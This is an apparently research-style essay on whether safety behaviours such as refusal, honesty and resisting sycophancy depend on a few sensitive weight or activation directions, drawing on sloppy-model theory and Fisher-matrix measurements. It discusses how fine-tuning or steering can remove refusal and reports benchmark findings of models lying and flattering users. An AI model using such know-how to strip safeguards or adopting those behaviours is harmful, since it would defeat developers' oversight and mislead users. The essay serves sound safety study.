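# Do safety-relevant behaviours in neural networks lie along a few stiff directions?

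## Parameters, sensitivity and the behaviours in question

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each continuation is. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, to be honest and to stand by a correct answer when a user objects. Later changes to the weights can undo this training, sometimes by accident. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also alter its internal state while it runs.

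How easily a safety-relevant behaviour can be removed depends partly on how many ways of changing the model affect it, and how strongly. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) describes models from biology and physics that respond strongly to a few combined changes of their parameters and hardly at all to the rest. It calls the influential combinations stiff and the others sloppy. If refusal or honesty depended on a few stiff directions, a small change along them could remove it, but a defender would at least know which directions to protect.

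### Weights, activations and outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. A simple layer maps h → Wh + b. The matrix W and the vector b are weights, which are the same for every text. The list h holds the activations, which depend on the text. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into output probabilities for the next token, and it produces a reply by drawing one token after another.

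Weight space is the space of all settings of the parameters, with one dimension per weight. A direction in it is a combined change to many weights, such as lowering one weight by twice as much as another rises. Activation space is the space of internal states at some point in the network. It typically has a few thousand dimensions, and a direction in it is a pattern across many units.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which moves the model through weight space. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and learns a change to each one, in the form of a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072.

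Steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Weights to Activations* that a common way to compute this vector is to take the difference in activations between contrasting prompts. The effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector, whereas full fine-tuning is hard to reverse. Applying the same method to harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. Directional ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a direction by removing the component of the activations along that direction.

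### How far a small change moves the output

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is measured here in nats and is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. If a change to the weights lowers that to about 43%, the divergence between the old and new refusal probabilities is 0.5 nats. A drop to 89.7% gives a divergence of about 0.00005 nats.

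For a small weight change d there is a formula that predicts the divergence without running the changed model:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

F is the Fisher matrix, with one row and one column for every weight. It is the average of ggᵀ over many prompts and replies sampled from the model, where the gradient g lists how fast a reply's log-probability rises with each weight. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for language models, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the step size. The formula has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when d is zero. The slope there is also zero, so the effect of a small step depends almost entirely on the curvature, meaning how steeply the divergence rises around that point.

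F has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. For a step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the formula reduces to ½λs². *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) gives the usual names for these directions, stiff for those with large eigenvalues and sloppy for those with small ones.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and F has diagonal entries of 50.005 and off-diagonal entries of 49.995. Its eigenvalues are 100, for raising both weights equally, and 0.01, for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. A step of 0.1 along the stiff direction gives ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 nats. The same step along the sloppy direction gives ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 nats, ten thousand times less. A sloppy step would have to be 10, a hundred times as long, to reach 0.5 nats, which fits the rule in Gutenkunst and colleagues that sensitivity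 is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. (The formula may no longer hold at that distance.) Changing either weight alone by 0.1 gives about 0.25 nats, so testing the weights one at a time would make them look equally important and would miss the sloppy direction.

F depends on the prompts used to compute it, so Springer and colleagues define a separate matrix for each skill. It also depends on the units of the weights, so rescaling a weight changes the eigenvalues, although the divergence caused by any actual edit stays the same.

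A less obvious problem is that KL divergence counts every change in the output, so it rises when a refusal is reworded as well as when it is dropped. Springer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the starting model already matches the ideal distribution of responses exactly, so that any departure is a loss. They call this assumption idealised and replace it in an appendix with a weaker one, which still assumes that the loss of safe behaviour grows at least as fast as the formula predicts. A stiff direction found on harmful prompts is therefore a good candidate for controlling refusal, but confirming that it does requires moving the model along it and counting the refusals.

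### Refusal, honesty and deference

**Refusal** is declining to carry out a request. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with unsafe content. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute it on a set of harmful prompts called HEx-PHI, using a language model to judge each reply. Earlier work often searched for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't". *REFLECTOR* (2026) describes two errors this method can make. It counts a reply like "I think it's illegal to do so" as a successful attack because the reply matches no phrase on the list, and harmful information can go undetected if it lacks the standard affirmative phrases. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds up when someone with the model's weights tries to remove it. It can be measured by the same attack success rate, taken after the attempt.

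A model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score on attack success rate, because no attack succeeds, but it is useless. *SLIM* (2026) therefore averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the share of benign prompts that the model does not refuse, which gives such a model 50 out of 100. Refusal can also be partial. The judge in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) sorts replies into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. The middle category has become more important since OpenAI, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), described training GPT-5 to help as far as it safely can instead of refusing outright. For a model trained this way, a direction that separates refusal from compliance may cover only part of the safety behaviour.

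**Honesty** here means saying what the model represents as true. It differs from accuracy, since a model can represent a false claim as true and repeat it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) combines the two, defining honesty as stating both what the model believes and what is factually accurate. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first give a model a prompt that supplies a reason to misstate some fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief, and the honesty score is one minus the share of lies.

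Measuring honesty separately from accuracy matters in practice because, across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). However, the honesty score does not count evasive answers as lies, so steering a model towards vagueness would raise its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, for a score of about 73, yet no model that Ren and colleagues show was openly honest on more than 46%. "Belief" here means consistent answers, which are evidence of what the network represents internally but do not measure it directly.

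**Deference** is yielding to a user or an authority. It is often right. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, for example, is responding to evidence. Sycophancy is the faulty form of deference. *PARROT* (2025) describes it as aligning with, validating or flattering a user's views even when this makes the answer less accurate. The benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measure different kinds of sycophancy. One measures how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, another how often it mirrors the user's opinions on politics or philosophy, and a third how far it protects the user's self-image.

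The commonly used flip rate, the share of answers that change after pushback, does not reliably distinguish good deference from bad, because the pushback may contain valid evidence that makes changing the answer rational (*BASIL*, 2025). Deference also depends on the kind of pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about 240 moral vignettes with and without the user's objection and took the difference in flips. Some objections asserted the opposite verdict, while others only disputed the answer. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). GPT-5-mini shifted by 38 percentage points under a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 5 under a hedged dispute, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 13 and 22 points respectively. A "deference direction" extracted from one kind of pressure therefore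 may not govern responses to the other.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much a model's confidence in a claim changes with the user's, rather than how often the model flips its answer. It excludes prompts that introduce new evidence, then uses judge models to estimate how confident the user and the reply each sound about the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's confidence on the user's, with both in log-odds. At a score of 20, a user who goes from undecided to 90% sure moves an undecided model to about 61%. In August 2026, flagship models' scores in conversation ranged from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scored 19. This score suits questions about small steps better than a flip rate does, because it can detect shifts too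 small to change the model's verdict.

### Concentration, sensitivity and separability

The idea that a behaviour "lies along a few stiff directions" combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The first, concentration, is that the behaviour depends on few directions. The second, sensitivity, is that small moves along those directions change the behaviour a lot. The third, separability, is that those directions affect the safety behaviour and little else.

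The two-weight model shows that concentration and sensitivity can occur separately. With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, it is both concentrated and sensitive. Dividing both eigenvalues by ten thousand leaves their ratio, and so the concentration, unchanged, but the model is no longer sensitive, because even the worst step of 0.1 produces a change of only 0.00005 nats. If both eigenvalues are 100 instead, the model is sensitive in every direction but no longer concentrated. Gutenkunst and colleagues report a similar lack of concentration in an ordinary model, where fitting a plane to data gives eigenvalues of roughly equal size. A plot of eigenvalues divided by their sum therefore does not show sensitivity, which is why Guo and colleagues report the size of the largest eigenvalue separately.

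Researchers often express concentration as a single number, the stable rank of a matrix, which is a rough count of the directions in which the matrix stretches its inputs most. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. For singular values of 100 and 0.01 it is almost exactly 1, and for 100 and 100 it is 2.

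Testing whether refusal is separable from other abilities requires a second Fisher matrix, computed on another task such as arithmetic. Suppose F, computed on harmful requests, is stiff in the direction where both weights rise together. If the arithmetic matrix is stiff in the same direction, refusal is still concentrated and sensitive, but any sizeable move along that direction also disturbs arithmetic. If the arithmetic matrix is stiff only in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls, an attacker can break refusal and leave arithmetic almost intact, and a defender can lock the refusal direction and let others retrain the rest.

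### A direction in activations is not a direction in weights

Much of the evidence on refusal and honesty comes from activations, while fine-tuning acts on weights. The local formula also has a version for activations, in which the added vector replaces d and the Fisher matrix has the matching size. An eigenvector of this matrix with a large eigenvalue is a high-sensitivity activation direction. The term "stiff" is best kept for weight directions, because the two are different objects.

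When a layer multiplies its input v by a matrix W, the gradient with respect to W for one example is the product of v and the change δ in the layer's output that would most affect the loss. A direction in weights thus links an input pattern to an output pattern, roughly "when v arrives, add δ". A steering vector contains only the output pattern, which is added whatever the input is. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the same point by writing steering as a change to the layer's bias, which does not depend on the input.

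This affects how much concentration in activations implies about concentration in weights. Springer and colleagues prove that if the output patterns δ lie within r dimensions, the layer's Fisher matrix has rank at most r × d. They use this bound to connect the activation findings to low-rank structure in the weights, and it is low compared with the layer's d² weights. But with one activation direction (r = 1) and d = 4,096, it still allows 4,096 weight directions, one for each independent input pattern. Concentration in weight space therefore has to be measured separately.

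Steering and fine-tuning also differ in which parts of a transformer block's output they can change. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small steering changes with small weight changes in a standard block, which computes an update and adds it to its own input. To first order, their effects are largely the same. But fine-tuning the weights that produce the update changes only the update, while steering after the block acts on the sum of the update and the input.

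Going from weights to activations is easier in principle, because calculus can be used to work out how a small weight change shifts the activations on a given text. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, did this for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They took one gradient step on a true-or-false task, averaged the resulting shift in activations over examples, and compared it with a steering vector built separately from true and false statements. The cosine between the two was about 0.58, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to perpendicular, so the two do overlap, but they are far from identical. They call the result preliminary, and it varied across layers. The calculation also assumes that the network responds linearly to weight changes, and for random changes in this model they found the linear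 range to be at a scale of around 0.0001.

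## What sloppy models are, and whether neural networks are sloppy

Researchers first noticed sloppiness in a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. The model had 48 unknown parameters, which they fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the plausible range of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made usefully precise predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and later experiments confirmed some of them. As Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) explain in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, the data had fixed the combinations of parameters that mattered for the model's behaviour and left the others free to vary.

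To find out whether this model was unusual, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as circadian rhythms, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they computed how much the simulated concentrations of molecules changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. The resulting matrix of sensitivities is the Fisher matrix for this kind of fit, and in all but one of the models its eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the parameters of these models could move over a thousand times further along the sloppiest direction than along the stiffest for the same change in behaviour.

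The eigenvalues were also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, each smaller than the one before by a similar factor, with no gap between the important and unimportant ones. The directions were hard to interpret because most mixed many parameters, and a stiff eigenvector can include arbitrary amounts of parameters that hardly matter. Finding a stiff direction is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

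### How many directions are "a few"?

When eigenvalues are spread evenly on a log scale, the number of stiff directions depends on how far someone can move the weights and how large a change counts. Suppose a model has 61 eigenvalues running from 1,000 down to 0.001, with ten steps to each factor of ten. The top ten make up 90% of the total and the top twenty make up 99%, but these shares don't determine how many directions matter. A step of length s along a direction with eigenvalue λ produces a change of ½λs². If a change of 0.5 nats counts and the longest possible step is 0.1, a direction needs an eigenvalue of at least 100 to matter, and 11 directions qualify. If steps of length 1 are possible, the threshold drops to 1 and 31 directions qualify.

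The stable rank of the same matrix is 2.7, because squaring the eigenvalues shrinks the others relative to the largest. Three reasonable summaries of one spectrum therefore give counts of about 3, 11 and 31. A claim that refusal depends on five weight directions needs a step length and a tolerance, unless the spectrum has a real gap, in which case a wide range of thresholds would give the same count.

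### The model manifold

Rescaling the parameters changes the count too. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, point out that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any positive definite matrix. In the two-weight model of the previous section, measuring the sloppy combination in units a hundred times larger makes both eigenvalues 100, so the model no longer looks sloppy.

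Describing a model by its predictions avoids this problem. The model manifold is the set of all predictions a model can make as its parameters vary. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a sum of two decaying exponentials, e^(−at) + e^(−bt), evaluated at three times. Each pair of decay rates gives three numbers, which define a point in three-dimensional space, and varying the rates traces out a curved surface. Distance along the surface measures how easily two settings could be told apart from noisy data. The points stay where they are when the units of a and b change, because only the parameter values that label them change.

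Sloppiness arises in the example because slowing one decay makes up for speeding up the other. Suppose both rates are 1, the readings are at times 1, 2 and 3, and each has noise of unit variance. Raising both rates by 0.1 changes the predictions by 0.004 nats. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount changes them by 0.00003 nats, over a hundred times less.

The surface has edges, for instance where one rate becomes infinite and its exponential vanishes, and at an edge the model reduces to a simpler one. For models with many parameters, each dimension of the surface is typically much narrower than the one before, by a roughly constant ratio. Researchers call this shape a hyperribbon. Models that predict smooth curves have this shape because fixing a few points on the curve leaves the values between them little room to vary, and each further fixed point leaves less. Transtrum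 and colleagues report that the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues approximate the ribbon's widths well when the parameters are logarithms of rates, so the spectra from biology were not just a result of the choice of units.

That remedy does not work for neural networks, because their weights can be negative, and there is no agreed substitute. One practical reason to use the raw weights is that ordinary gradient descent takes its steps in them, so their eigenvalues are relevant to what training will change. But in some networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the eigenvalues without affecting the output.

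### Objections to the sloppy-models programme

*Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* recounts how the findings set off a wide debate about whether there are basic limits to modelling living systems. One objection is that a model can be sloppy and still have parameters that data could determine. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) examined six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter growth-factor model. They found that perfect, noise-free data would determine the parameters of all six, at least locally, meaning that no other setting close by gives the same output. Poor estimates of such a model's parameters therefore reflect noisy or limited data.

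The objection works because sloppiness, like concentration, depends on the ratio of eigenvalues, while identifiability depends on whether the smallest eigenvalue is above zero and, in practice, on how it compares with the noise. A direction in a language model can also be sloppy relative to the stiffest one and still be sensitive enough for an attacker to use.

In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out that experiments chosen to pin down the parameters can make details the model left out relevant, so that the model fits badly. The mechanisms that matter vary from one experiment to the next. So even if better data could in principle determine every parameter, collecting it may show that the model was wrong.

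Transtrum and colleagues argue that sloppiness is the underlying reason the world is comprehensible, since a few combinations of microscopic details govern what we observe. They accept that small Fisher eigenvalues alone cannot establish this, and they base their argument on the shape of the manifold. But calling that shape a hyperribbon describes it without explaining what causes it. The smooth-curve argument provides a cause for many scientific models, though it should not apply to neural networks because they are too flexible.

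### Image networks and their shared path

The early evidence on neural networks came from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian is closely related to the Fisher matrix when a model fits its data well. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) found a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a small number of outliers far above it. Adding parameters enlarged the bulk, and changing the data affected the outliers. Some of the near-zero eigenvalues come from the architecture, because the symmetries of multi-layer networks force many eigenvalues to be exactly zero.

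In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks by their predictions rather than their weights. They trained 2,296 configurations to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, regularisation, treatment of the images and random starting point. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 models. Each model assigns probabilities to ten classes for 50,000 training images, so it is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The researchers computed the distance between every pair of points and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved those distances.

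Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure and fifty preserved 98%. The figures were 84% and 96% in a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 63% and 95% for CIFAR-10 images that the networks had not trained on. Architecture affected a network's path the most, followed by the training algorithm. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

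In a follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) put the share for the first two dimensions at 71% and asked why so few dimensions account for so much. They argue that the reason must lie in the task and the data rather than in limited flexibility, since a large enough network can fit even random labels. The predictions such a network could make fill the whole space, but training passes through only a thin ribbon of it. They found that the eigenvalues of the correlations within images, text and sound fall off steeply and spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the data are themselves sloppy. They also trained simple linear models on the same photographs. These fitted less well but traced a similar ribbon, and a map built from the linear models alone represented the deep networks almost as faithfully as a map built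 from all the models.

Linear models have the advantage that the mathematics can be done exactly. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples and K the n by n matrix of correlations between the inputs. Each step of gradient descent with step size α gives

r_new = (I − αK) r

so the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ per step. Mao and colleagues assume eigenvalues of 1, e^(−c), e^(−2c) and so on. With c = 1 and α = 0.5, ten steps cut the error along the first eigenvector to a thousandth of its starting value, along the second to 13% and along the fifth only to 91%. Every model learns the same patterns in the same order.

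Differences in starting weights add a spread around this common path. The variation along many training runs therefore has one part from the target answers, which dominates the largest eigenvalues, and one from the random start, which dominates the small ones. Mao and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of the target part decay at least geometrically. For 50 examples and c = 0.2, their bound puts the 21st eigenvalue of this part below a thousandth of the first, and in their experiments the decay was about twice as fast as the bound. The spread grows when the starting weights are large compared with the weights to be learned. Long training can also increase it by bringing out the differences between starting points. That fits their report that deep networks started very far from the usual settings do not follow a low-dimensional path.

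In the linear model, all of this applies to weight space, because with unit noise the Fisher matrix of the weights has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K. Sloppy data therefore produce sloppy weights. For deep networks, Mao and colleagues cite only earlier work that found the two spectra to be closely related. Their percentages describe predictions, and they stress that the weights of the networks differ vastly. Because very different weights can give the same predictions, fifty dimensions of predictions are not equivalent to fifty weight directions. The claim about causes also rests on a resemblance between linear and deep networks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

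### Where the curvature is zero

The Fisher matrix describes only the quadratic part of the divergence. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which this part is zero in some directions.

In the two-exponential example, when both rates equal 1, raising one and lowering the other by s changes the reading at time t by about s²t²e^(−t). This change has no term proportional to s, so the Fisher eigenvalue for this direction is exactly zero. The divergence still grows as s⁴ for small s, so doubling a small step multiplies it by 16 instead of 4. It is 0.00003 nats at s = 0.1, as given earlier, and 0.77 nats at s = 1, where the rates are 0 and 2. Raising both rates by 1, which is the stiff direction, gives only 0.14 nats, so at this step size the direction with zero eigenvalue has over five times the effect of the stiff one.

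The theory sums up this behaviour in a number called the learning coefficient. Near the trained parameters is a region of settings whose divergence from them is less than some small ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks as a power of ε, and the learning coefficient is the exponent. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a direction along which the divergence rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the coefficient, one along which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one with no effect adds nothing. The two exponentials at equal rates have a coefficient of 3/4, whereas an ordinary two-parameter model has 1.

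The Fisher matrix alone cannot distinguish a direction in which parameters can move any distance with little effect on the output from one in which only small moves have little effect. The shorter paper by Gutenkunst and colleagues compares two estimates of the uncertainty in one prediction of the growth-factor model. The estimate based on curvature was far too wide because it ignored the higher-order terms, which constrain the parameters in the sloppy directions. A safeguard can therefore survive every test that uses small steps along a direction, even though a larger step along it would remove refusal.

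### A test on Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested whether the higher-order terms matter in a real language model, Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters and 154 public snapshots from its training. The model's task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 16 feed-forward blocks. The researchers shifted the weights of each of these 144 components separately, in random directions, and compared the actual divergence with the quadratic formula's prediction.

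The formula was almost exact near the trained weights. When the random shifts were about 2.5% of the typical size of the weights, the average divergence differed from the formula by 0.04%. The difference was 0.65% at 10% and nearly 10% at 40%, where many of the shifts noticeably changed the model's predictions. Earlier estimates of the learning coefficient in models of this size used a sampling method whose standard settings move each weight by several times its magnitude. Ji and colleagues conclude that these estimates reflect how the loss behaves far from the trained model.

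These results support using the Fisher matrix for small changes to a language model, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. A random shift spreads over millions of directions, so it tests the average behaviour of the loss, whereas an attacker would choose one direction and follow it for as long as it helps.

The spectra had no gap. Over the range the measurements covered best, each tenfold reduction in the curvature threshold roughly quadrupled the number of directions above it, and at lower thresholds the number grew faster still. In the classic sloppy spectrum, each tenfold reduction adds a fixed number of directions instead. Directions in Pythia's components therefore become more numerous towards the sloppy end, which makes the components less concentrated than the biological models. For a typical attention head, the published figures imply very roughly 280 directions with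 curvature above 0.0001 and 4,300 above 0.000001. Those 4,300 are only 0.2% of the head's 2.1 million possible directions, but they are still far more than a few.

The choice of units affected the results here too. Ji and colleagues measured shifts relative to the typical size of the weights, which grows during training, so they had to choose between using the final size throughout and the current size at each snapshot. With the final size, the total curvature of one attention head was almost the same at the start and end of training (0.048 and 0.050), but with the current size it rose about fiftyfold.

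They also compared each component's curvature with the effect of switching it off. During training, a component's total curvature tended to change along with this effect (a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for other trends), though much of the shared change was common to the whole model. For the 26 components that carry out the bracket matching, the correlation was 0.56, but the number of constrained directions was almost uncorrelated with the effect (0.09). As these components became more important, the model became more sensitive along directions it already used. Sensitivity can evidently grow in a real network while concentration stays much the same.

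The study covers one model, Pythia-1B, and one artificial task. At the end of training, a component's estimated learning coefficient correlated fairly well with its importance on the artificial strings (0.64), but only weakly on brackets in natural text (0.16). Pythia-1B is also a base model that has not been trained to refuse requests.

### What to expect of a single behaviour

The Fisher spectrum of a behaviour such as refusal therefore probably falls off steeply, with a small share of weight directions carrying most of the curvature, but this evidence gives little reason to expect a sharp cutoff. Mao and colleagues argue that the task shapes what a network learns, so refusal could be an exception. It is close to a yes-or-no decision, and such a simple target might produce a narrower ribbon than sorting photographs into ten classes or predicting text in general. Finding out requires measuring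 refusal directly, because the answer can't be inferred from the spectra of image classifiers or bracket matching.

A Fisher matrix computed from m gradients has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has. If a researcher records one refusal probability on each of 100 prompts, the matrix has at most 100 directions with any curvature, and fewer if the prompts are similar. A low count of such directions is therefore informative only if it stays low as the number and variety of prompts increase.

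The theory is more helpful for explaining how training on one behaviour affects another. Mao and colleagues suggest that further training on new data makes only small changes to a sloppy model's predictions. But fine-tuning on harmless data does not always leave refusal nearly intact, so this does not hold for language models in general. Transtrum and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that predictions stay constrained as long as they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. Fine-tuning data therefore constrain a model only along the directions that are stiff for those data. If a direction is stiff for refusal but sloppy for the new task, the model can move along it and lose refusal without raising the training loss.

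Testing whether such directions exist, which is the question of separability, requires a second Fisher matrix. A flat stretch in the fine-tuning loss also need not lead to harmful behaviour. Training would have to move the model along it, and higher-order terms may eventually oppose that movement.

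## Measuring how sharply refusal depends on the weights

Guo and colleagues measured the curvature of refusal directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. They estimated one Fisher matrix on harmful requests and another on science questions, then compared their eigenvalues. The model had already learned to refuse before they started, and gave unsafe answers to only 6.2% of the harmful requests in their test set.

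### From prompts to eigenvalues

The measurement starts with 100 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. Each has a fixed target answer, an explicit refusal written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the control task, Guo and colleagues used 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset, with the correct answers as targets.

For each pair they computed the gradient g of the target's log-probability, which takes one pass forward through the model and one pass back. They then averaged the products of the gradients with themselves:

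F̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ, with N = 100

A Fisher matrix covering all eight billion weights would be far too large to store, so they estimated a separate one for each block, meaning one weight matrix in one layer. The model has 224 blocks, seven in each of its 32 layers. The last weight matrix in each feed-forward part has about 59 million weights, so even the Fisher matrix for that one block would have more than three quadrillion entries.

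F̂ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a 100 by 100 matrix with entries gᵢ·gⱼ/N, where gᵢ·gⱼ is the inner product of two gradients, so we can compute them without writing F̂ out. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) describes this shortcut for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,500 samples.

The small matrix also makes it easier to see that the eigenvalues depend on how long the gradients are and how closely their directions align. If all 100 gradients are parallel, only one eigenvalue is above zero, whereas perpendicular gradients of equal length give 100 equal eigenvalues. So if the spectrum for refusal is concentrated, a weight change that makes one target refusal more likely tends to make the others more likely too.

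### Refusal compared with science questions

Guo and colleagues kept the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block. They then calculated how much of the total the largest one held, and how much the five largest held, adding up over blocks. These are the results for the last three layers and for the model as a whole:

| Share of the top-64 total | Layer 29 | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
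| Refusal, largest | 0.626 | 0.718 | 0.431 | 0.491 |
| Science, largest | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.271 |
| Refusal, top five | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| Science, top five | 0.397 | 0.473 | 0.365 | 0.516 |

Refusal is clearly the more concentrated of the two, especially near the output. But the sums run over blocks, so the 0.491 covers one direction in every block, possibly as many as 224 in the whole model. A direction that combines weights from several blocks cannot appear in this analysis.

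They also estimated the number of important directions with the Kaiser criterion, which counts the eigenvalues that are larger than average. These are the eigenvalues whose share of the total is above 1/n, where n is the dimension of the matrix. The count was 8 for refusal and 11 for science questions. These counts make sense only if n is something like the number of eigenvalues or examples, because with n at 59 million practically every non-zero eigenvalue would pass. In that case the threshold depends on the sample size, so the count of 8 is partly a result of how many prompts were used. A very large first eigenvalue also lowers the count, because it leaves a smaller share for the rest.

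Nearly all of the difference between the two tasks is in that first eigenvalue. Without it, the next four account for about 33% of what remains for refusal and 34% for science questions, based on the averages in the table. Layer 30 is an exception, with 45% for refusal and 32% for science questions. So the typical refusal spectrum has one direction per block that stands out, followed by a tail much like the one for science questions.

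### What a hundred gradients can show

The rank cannot exceed the number of gradients, so a block with 59 million weights will look low-rank here whatever the behaviour. The shares in the table are more informative. If the gradients were orthogonal and equally long, the largest of the top 64 eigenvalues would be 1/64 of the total, or 0.016. The largest share is far above that for both tasks, so answering science questions is concentrated too, and only the comparison with the control can show that refusal is special.

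Gradients that agree only weakly can produce numbers like these. Suppose all 100 gradients are equally long and every pair has the same cosine c. The largest eigenvalue then accounts for (1 + 99c)/(64 + 36c) of the sum of the top 64. A cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, gives 0.49, and a cosine of 0.18 gives 0.27.

A single odd example could also produce one large eigenvalue. If the gradients are all perpendicular but one is eight times as long as the others, the largest eigenvalue is 0.50 of the total. Long gradients tend to come from targets to which the model assigns low probability, so one strangely worded refusal might dominate a block.

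Adding examples would help to tell these cases apart. Another check is whether the directions still matter for new prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, while studying why models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They took the ten leading gradient directions from 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, then computed the average gradient on 200 new harmful prompts. Across three models, the ten directions captured 82% to 89% of the average gradient's squared length.

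In a space with so many dimensions, that overlap can't be a sampling accident. It is good evidence that a few directions matter for refusals in general, at least in the layers that were trained. But averaging the gradients cancels much of what differs between them, so the overlap for a single prompt could be considerably lower.

### Stock refusals and the control task

Refusals often begin with the same few words, which is one reason for their gradients to resemble one another. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works out the effect for the first token of the reply. At the model's final layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations is

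W(p − e)

where W holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and e is a list with a 1 for the target token and 0 everywhere else. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same vector for "I". The rest depends on the model's predictions, which may also be similar across harmful prompts.

Labunets proves that the stable rank of the matrix of targets is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. If 80% of the refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25, and if ten openings are equally common, it is 10. To test whether this carries over to the gradients, Labunets used the same 80 harmful prompts and the same small open model, OLMo-2-1B, throughout, and varied only the target refusals, drawing their openings from a pool of 1 to 16. From the middle of the network to the last layer, the stable rank of the gradients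 generally rose with the number of openings. Labunets also traces the effect into the activations themselves. The gradients in this test are with respect to activations, but they are one of the two factors in every weight gradient, so refusals with the same opening should make weight gradients more alike.

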